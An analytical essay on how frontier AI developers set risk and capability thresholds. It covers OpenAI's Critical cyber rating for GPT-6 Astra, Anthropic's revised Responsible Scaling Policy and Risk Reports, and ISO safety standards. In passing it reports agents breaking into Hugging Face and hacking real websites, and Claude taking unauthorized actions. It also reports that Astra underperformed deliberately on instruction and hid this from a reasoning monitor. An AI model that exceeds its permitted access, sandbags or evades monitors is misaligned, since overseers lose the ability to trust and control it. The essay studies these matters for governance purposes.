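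The difficulty of estimating risk is the only consideration that clearly favours capability thresholds. Deciding how much hacking skill is too much also requires a value judgement about harm, even if nobody puts a figure on that harm. A company under pressure can choose a lenient capability test as easily as a low risk estimate. The case therefore depends on whether developers can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty than they can estimate risks. Koessler and colleagues took this to be true in 2024.

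### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, came to a similar view in February 2025. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as an effective compromise, more closely linked to risk than compute thresholds and easier to apply than risk thresholds. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI lacks that history, may fail in new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum also thinks a multilateral discussion of the values involved should come before risk thresholds are set.

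It accepts that a capability threshold alone may miss how people use a system after release. It describes Meta's approach as a possible middle way. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent and scenarios that could produce them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios.

Both groups expect risk thresholds to play a larger role if estimation improves, but they differ on what companies should do until then. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, and to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. The Frontier Model Forum writes of using risk thresholds "if and when" robust methods exist, and gives its members no date or task. Its members are the companies that a risk threshold would constrain, so they have little reason to hurry.

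### How the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks work

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it by early December 2026. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Legal compute thresholds help determine the company's duties under the new framework, but the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Together, the two documents roughly follow the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues proposed, with compute as a filter and capabilities as the trigger.

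OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative" score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with expert testing or outside evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, then judges from all the evidence, not the scores alone, whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk of severe harm remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

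OpenAI therefore assesses residual risk, as an organisation following ISO 31000 would, but it has published no figure to compare that risk with. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition gives a severity but not the probability that a risk threshold also needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, called the new version clearly better than the old one but objected that the parts on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, and so did not commit OpenAI to much.

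Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also pairs capability levels with safeguards, and adds earlier alerts like the one Gemini 2.5 Pro set off. Koessler and colleagues cite it as an example of using risk models to identify which capabilities could lead to severe harm. They considered Google's 2018 AI principles closer to a risk threshold, though a very vague one. Under those principles, the company would proceed with a materially risky application only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

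### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 a model reached Critical, the highest capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for the first time. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards such a model would need, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

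The decision came just after a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, while testing was still under way. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent.

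These measures took substantial computing power and time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. The company kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, initially restricting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

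So OpenAI halted only some development. It could argue that this was enough, since the halt was to last only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and it specified new ones in August. But OpenAI itself decided what was suitable, and it described the new requirements in blog posts without changing the framework. On 18 August, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Astra came out before any new version did, the reverse of the order OpenAI had expected in 2025.

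The case still shows an advantage of capability thresholds. OpenAI could act within a day, on incomplete tests, without first estimating how many criminals might use Astra or what they would attack. The threshold's contribution is uncertain, because the Hugging Face incident had already led the company to tighten its security.

Outside testers found a large increase in capability, though their results differed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, in a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing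 GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but concludes that criminals using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Both of OpenAI's conditions include the word "hardened", so whether Astra met them depends partly on what counts as hardened.

A test published in December supports OpenAI's judgement. The UK government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that one of those runs took little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched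 off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is good evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't measure how often a paying customer could get them to do it.

The Critical rating has the same limit. OpenAI describes three catastrophic scenarios for a model like Astra: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The rating means that the model has abilities relevant to these scenarios, but it does not give the probability of any of them, with or without safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared that it had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but did not state how much risk remained.

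OpenAI's published figures don't show whether Astra's release raised or lowered the danger. In a test of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of nearly five. But if Astra's greater hacking ability also makes each request that gets through five times as likely to end in serious damage, the risk stays about the same. The test doesn't predict how often such requests will succeed in real use, because they are much harder to refuse than ordinary ones and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the model's refusals. To estimate the change in risk, OpenAI would need the kind of risk model that capability thresholds let it do without.

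### The difficulty of measuring capabilities

In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research and development, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had been one of the first companies to use capability thresholds, and has since followed a different policy. Developers chose thresholds over direct estimates of risk because thresholds seemed more reliable, but they lose much of that reliability if deciding whether a model has crossed one is a matter of opinion.

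The OpenAI system card for Astra contains several examples of the same problem of models outgrowing tests. Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of browser flaws, even at its lowest setting, and OpenAI suspects that exposure to known flaws in training inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI wrote a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. It also retired two older hacking evaluations because they had become too easy.

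How testers count refusals can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Astra scored 63% on questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as its indicative threshold. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%.

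Capability thresholds often come from expert opinion. For three new tests of advanced biological design, OpenAI set preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing them was difficult. A developer can measure a model's score precisely and still have to guess what score would make the model dangerous. Campos and colleagues ask experts for similar guesses, and more of them, when they build a risk model.

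AI self-improvement, the area that troubled Anthropic, shows how wide the gap between a test and a threshold can be. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it has as much impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test consists of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, which OpenAI considers short of the High level. Informed people could easily disagree about whether a model that can do this is worth less than a mid-career engineer.

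Koessler and colleagues wrote before these problems became acute, but their argument suggests a response. Developers have to choose between imperfect measures, and switching to a risk threshold would not remove the measurement problem, because estimates of risk also depend on capabilities. A company that can't tell how well its model can hack also can't tell how likely the model is to help a criminal succeed, and it faces further uncertainty about the criminals, their targets and the targets' defences.

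A risk estimate would let the company account for its doubt about a model's capabilities, however. Suppose that experts give a 30% chance that a model has passed a dangerous threshold. They put the annual risk of a major attack at 10% if it has and 1% if it hasn't. The combined annual risk is then 3.7%, which the company can compare with its tolerance. With a capability threshold, the company has to treat the model as either above the line or below it.

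Defenders of thresholds can answer that a careful company will treat a model as above the threshold when it is unsure. OpenAI strengthened security for Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical capability. It also applies its High safeguards for biology as a precaution, without firm proof that the model would help a novice make a weapon. This policy imposes safeguards before they are needed, which slows down legitimate users such as security researchers. It is also much harder to follow when the next level requires a halt, because the company then has a strong commercial reason to conclude that its model is still just below that level.

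Precaution also fails if testers have no reason to doubt a result. When instructed to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such a model if it tried to underperform in secret. Astra was following instructions, and it did not try to disguise its errors when told only that its reasoning was monitored. But if a future model hid deliberate errors unprompted, its developer would see a low score, confidently conclude that the model was below the threshold, and leave the stronger safeguards off. A risk estimate based on the same score would also be too low.

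## The case for judging overall risk against benefits and competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company still lists dangerous capabilities, but it no longer promises to stop if its safeguards for them fall short. It now estimates how much risk its models pose, asks whether their benefits justify it, and considers what other developers are doing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July and seems to have stayed in force through November.

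### Why Anthropic stopped promising an acceptable absolute risk

Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now thinks this was the wrong promise, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

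Suppose two companies have equal numbers of customers. The careful company's model carries a 0.5% annual chance of a disaster through misuse and its rival's carries 2%, so the total is about 2.5%. If the careful company withdraws its model and all its customers switch to the rival, including the criminals, the rival's risk doubles to 4% and society is worse off. If only a tenth of them switch, the total falls to 2.2%. Withdrawal reduces the total risk only if fewer than a quarter switch. The case for keeping the model available therefore depends on how many customers would switch to competitors, which a company with a product to sell is badly placed to judge.

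The risk from a rival may also depend on what the careful company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's releases push its competitors to move faster, Anthropic is causing part of the danger it treats as unavoidable.

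Campos criticized a version of this reasoning in 2023 as the "white knight clause". It was then only an exception to the policy, but since version 3.0 it has been the reason for the policy's whole structure.

That structure separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Both lists cover the same four dangers:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapon;
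- models that can stand in for the few specialists able to develop new ones;
- misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, that work in sensitive settings where they could carry out sabotage;
- models that automate research, above all research on AI.

For each danger, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. For known weapons, the argument must cover individuals and small teams who use the model as customers or steal its weights. This recommendation resembles the risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues described, but it uses the word "significantly" where they would use a number. Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard it recommends for the industry by itself. It expects to do so for known weapons and misalignment, but for automated research it says only that it expects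 to lead the industry.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Internal models matter because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

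For each type of danger, the report must present the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. It must then analyse the absolute risk that remains, which ISO calls residual risk. Anthropic must also assess the overall risk and explain whether and why the benefits justify it. Later reports must disclose where the company's safeguards departed from what earlier reports described.

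Anthropic may also argue from marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that already posed by other companies' models. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

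Much of this fits ISO 31000 well, including the attention to competitors and benefits. But the guideline also calls for setting criteria in advance, and Anthropic has not specified how much benefit would justify a given level of risk. Google's 2018 principles didn't specify this either.

The benefits may include Anthropic's ability to pursue its mission and contribute to safety research and policy. The August 2026 report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. These benefits could be real, but they make the test hard to fail. A company that counts its own place at the frontier as a benefit to the world always has a reason to stay there, and that reason grows stronger as the technology becomes more dangerous.

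### What the policy gave up

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise. It also stopped specifying lists of controls for future capability levels, which Anthropic had found too rigid.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about risk, Anthropic will delay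 until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careless. The collective action argument is about this situation, and it is probably where a halt would matter most. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case. It added a statement to this effect in version 3.1 in April, and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

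Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. A commitment to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. If the company drops the commitment when rivals catch up, its staff, customers and regulators have reason to trust its next one less.

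The defence is that Anthropic would not have kept the old promise anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the centre where Koessler and colleagues worked on thresholds, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports for improving transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the reports. It withheld its verdict until it could see how Anthropic carried out the policy and how competitors responded.

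### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It covers models in use on 15 July, including Model 2, which the company has no plans to release.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic graded the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the document, reports that the grade for automated research stayed at low, though Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had become too easy. But METR, which reviewed the February report, gives the February grade as very low, so this risk seems to have gone up too.

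Anthropic also revised its view of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon after finding a gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should block help with such weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. In the terms of Campos and colleagues, the KCI for those users was zero while the company believed it was high. Anthropic published its first Risk Report during those eleven months, so its first estimate of the remaining risk relied on filters that were partly switched off. Outsiders later learned of the mistake because Anthropic has to report on its safeguards as well as its models.

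The report bases its misalignment grade on a chain of claims, each with a probability stated in words. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without detection. It considers them very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects much of their behaviour. If they had such misalignment, it would be "somewhat likely" that the company's precautions would reduce the catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the risk from each kind of misalignment is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would be expected to cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

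This is a risk model in words, and its result depends heavily on how readers interpret them. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and think safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm. Another might take it to mean 1 in 20 and think safeguards would prevent half. Both accept everything Anthropic has claimed, but the second reader's expected harm is 2.5% of the possible harm, more than 80 times the first reader's 0.03%.

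Anthropic's claims implied that the risk was very low, but it raised the grade to low because it had become less certain of them. This works as a rough safety margin, and Mowshowitz agrees with the adjustment, though he is less convinced by the claims themselves. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch a model that misbehaves, but he points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, which included three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the report does not include cyberattacks among the main threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but the omission means that Anthropic's overall assessment gives little weight to the danger that led OpenAI to halt work on Astra that same month.

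METR's two reviews show that outsiders can partly test these grades. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR later saw a private version of the August report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. METR could agree with "low" more easily than it could have confirmed a figure, because the word is more open to different interpretations.

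These grades are results of risk analysis, not risk tolerances, and Anthropic has set no limit to compare them with. A limit stated in words would be enough for ISO 31000. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop training whenever a grade rose above low. The policy attaches no such consequence to any grade, so the rise from very low to low did not by itself oblige the company to change its plans.

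### How marginal risk can hide a rising total

The weakness of marginal risk is its moving baseline. Alaga and Chen warned in 2025 that total risk can rise unnoticed when developers judge each release against what is already on the market.

Suppose current models carry a 1% annual chance of disaster, and developers accept a new model if it raises the risk by no more than 10% of its current level. If each release uses the full allowance, the first takes the risk to 1.1% and the second to 1.21%. The risk reaches about 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty. Every developer has followed the rule, but nobody has decided that either of those risks is acceptable. If the 10% allowance were instead measured from the original 1%, it would have ruled out the second release.

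Marginal risk can mislead even when the baseline doesn't change. If ten companies offer equally capable models and criminals can use any of them, withdrawing one model barely reduces the risk. Each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is close to zero while the public faces, say, a 5% annual chance of disaster. Anthropic's argument about collective action explains why no company has a reason to withdraw its model in that situation, but it doesn't make the 5% risk acceptable.

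French rail and metro safety uses a much stricter comparative rule. Under GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Risk cannot rise from one generation to the next, and any improvement becomes part of the next baseline. An existing metro line also has years of accident records and a level of safety that passengers have lived with, whereas an AI developer's baseline may be a competitor's model that came out last month and that nobody has judged safe enough.

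Even the French rule would need changes before it could limit the total risk from AI. A new metro system usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model is often used alongside existing ones, and two equally risky models used by different people carry about twice the risk of one. Tests are also too imprecise to enforce a ban on any increase in risk. If evaluators can't detect increases of less than 10%, a company could pass every comparison while its models' risk still grows as in the example above.

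Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company must describe absolute risk in every report and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. A reader who compares the February and August reports can see that the risk from misalignment rose. But the label "low" could cover a fivefold increase as easily as a small one, and the policy sets no level of absolute risk above which Anthropic can no longer rely on a small marginal contribution to justify going ahead. If the industry's absolute risk became high, Anthropic could still go ahead after explaining itself more fully and obtaining more approvals.

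### The decisions of November 2026

Anthropic reached its threshold for automated AI research in November, based on a forecast. It considers the threshold met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The acceleration must also seem likely to continue. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective in one year, a gain that would normally take two years.

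Under Anthropic's February wording of this definition, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The company revised the definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold or find a way around it when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that technically falls short of a threshold.

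According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of the report that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

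Anthropic disclosed its decision on 10 November in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale. It had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and the filing did not identify the future models or quantify the acceleration Anthropic expected from them. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, described the decision as Anthropic activating part of its policy.

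At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security and more thorough tests of its models' alignment and safeguards. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must publish its progress in Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews. These plans do not require it to slow down. The promise to delay would have applied if Anthropic had had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop a highly capable model, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only two months before. There was also no sign that every competitor could show it had catastrophic risk under control.

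On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would nevertheless delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects. The aim was to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

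Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and limited its own staff's use of one while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six-week delay as a delay to a release, but Rojas and Ortutay describe it as a delay to training. Anthropic paused releases for a different reason, having found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models needed.

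That pause comes closest to following a rule. It holds more capable models back until better safeguards are ready, as Campos and colleagues recommend. To check it, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifiers had to stop and how far short they fell. The decision to postpone training is harder to trace to any rule. The policy did not require it, and Amodei mentioned neither the threshold Anthropic had just met nor an estimate of risk when he explained it.

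An earlier pause had a clearer trigger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents became known in late July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved staff into security and related work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job. That condition for resuming work was more definite than anything in the policy itself.

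Defenders of flexibility can fairly point out that Anthropic's judgement led it to be more cautious in November than its written commitments required. The delay also weakens the claim that one company cannot afford to slow down while others continue. Amodei called the delays to release and internal use costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, however, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt that the old policy could have required. Amodei still wants the law to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That rule would be much like the one his company had given up, but it would also bind competitors.

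Amodei has said that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory. If training starts on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell from the policy whether the company's security and alignment reached the level it had in mind in November or it settled for less.

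## The case for safety engineering standards over ISO 31000

Anthropic's policy sets no limit on the risk to the public, yet it fits much of ISO 31000 because the standard deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, whatever those are. Some researchers therefore want frontier AI developers to base their risk management on safety engineering, whose standards aim to stop machinery and medical devices from injuring people.

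*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists 39 unsolved problems, without proposing solutions. In nearly half of these, frontier AI or the way developers handle it conflicts with established risk management. The others mostly come from a lack of scientific agreement or a failure to apply existing methods.

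Ziosi and colleagues keep ISO 31000's sequence of stages, but within each stage they give priority to Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft product standards. They prefer Guide 51 because it gives more specific guidance where the main aim is to protect human life.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of helping criminals black out a city and a 60% chance of doubling its developer's revenue. Under ISO 31000, both possibilities are risks and the company may consider them together, but under Guide 51 only the blackout is a risk.

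Ziosi and colleagues describe the Guide 51 definition as concerning harm to people, but it also includes damage to property and the environment. That matters for cyberattacks, many of which injure nobody. Even so, the definition doesn't make clear whether stolen money or data counts as damaged property, and it doesn't obviously cover discrimination or loss of privacy.

ISO/IEC also divides the probability of harm into people's exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a cyberattack, these could be the number of companies that criminals can reach, the chance that an attack succeeds, and victims' ability to restore their systems from backups. A capability threshold does not account for exposure or the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

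The two standards also differ on whose values determine the limit. Under ISO 31000, an organisation's risk criteria should reflect its own values, although it should also consider stakeholders' views. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". It gives no figure, and it lets standards committees consider cost-effectiveness and a product's suitability for its purpose. Benefits and costs therefore help determine how much harm is tolerable, but gains are not counted alongside the harm.

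ISO/IEC adds a warning that suits frontier AI: a lack of past incidents does not necessarily mean that a risk is low.

European standards bodies have moved away from the ISO 31000 definition. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas standards for the Act need to protect individuals. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national bodies for comment in May. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the German listing, states that the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* explains that it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This scope fills one of the gaps in Guide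 51.

However, this is limited evidence about frontier AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the standards now in development focus on high-risk AI systems, a legal category for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Those systems have a defined purpose, which general-purpose models lack. Like ISO 31000, the draft also requires each provider to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

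### The Oxford comparison

Six months before *Open Problems*, some of the same researchers published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). It compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with both kinds of standard: ISO 31000, its AI companion ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51, and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

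They found that the frameworks tended not to define risk and connected their thresholds to severity and likelihood only implicitly, so outsiders can't tell whether the top level for hacking and the top level for biology represent similar amounts of risk. A few frameworks restrict which risks they cover. OpenAI, for example, required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A company that applies such a test strictly would leave out harm that builds up slowly and could still be remedied, however large it becomes.

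Product safety standards also contain specific rules that developers could copy. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the devices could affect the danger. Developers also rely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic previously decided whether a model needed a full assessment by checking whether it was notably more capable than earlier ones, and Meta chose its tests by looking at comparable models. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether either company examined the differences as ISO 14971 would require. Guide 51 also calls for evaluating risk both before and after safeguards are in place. Microsoft did this, but most of the other companies did not clearly do so.

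The frameworks were ahead of the standards in other ways. Some had channels for reporting serious incidents, early indicators that trigger deeper testing, and stress tests by outsiders, which are rare or missing in the general standards. The comparison therefore recommended combining the frameworks with the standards, and did not choose between Guide 51 and ISO 31000. Campos co-wrote the comparison, and Papadatos, who wrote the SaferAI framework with him, co-wrote *Open Problems*. So the preference for safety standards partly develops the SaferAI proposal, and the papers do not independently support each other.

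### Which treatment options protect the public

ISO 31000 lists seven options for treating a risk. This table applies them to the risk that criminals misuse a model.

| Option in ISO 31000 | What a developer might do | Effect on the risk to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Cancel a model with strong hacking skills | Falls, unless users switch to a more dangerous model |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Release the model early to win customers | Rises |
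| Remove the risk source | Leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data | Falls |
| Change the likelihood | Block requests for help with attacks | Falls |
| Change the consequences | Help hospitals restore their systems faster after an attack | Falls |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance against lawsuits | Stays about the same |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Record the risk and release the model | Stays the same |

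Suppose a model has a 1% annual chance of enabling an attack that costs other companies $500 million, and the developer would be liable for all of it. The developer's expected loss is $5 million a year. If it buys full insurance for $6 million a year, an attack would cost it nothing beyond the premium, but the chance of an attack would still be 1%. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, which helps companies that lose money but not people who are killed.

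Insurance can reduce the danger indirectly if the insurer demands better safeguards or charges less for a safer model. A contract can also reduce it if it passes responsibility to a business better able to prevent misuse. But in both cases it is the safeguards that protect the public, and a developer could have installed them without sharing the risk.

Retaining a risk does not reduce the danger to people outside the company. It may be reasonable when the risk is already very small, and every safety standard leaves some risk. But ISO 31000 lists retention alongside measures that reduce danger, so a company can describe a large risk as treated because its managers have knowingly accepted it.

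ISO 31000 defines a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives, so even the options that look protective depend on which objective is at stake. A developer that defines its risk as damage to its reputation could change the consequences of an attack by hiring a public relations firm, or remove a source of the risk by ending outside tests that might embarrass it, without protecting anyone from the attack.

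Ziosi and colleagues deal with this by replacing the term "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation", which covers only measures that make harm less likely or less severe and explicitly excludes transferring or accepting a risk. In their process, a developer can still accept a risk after mitigation, but only if the risk meets the criteria the developer set at the start.

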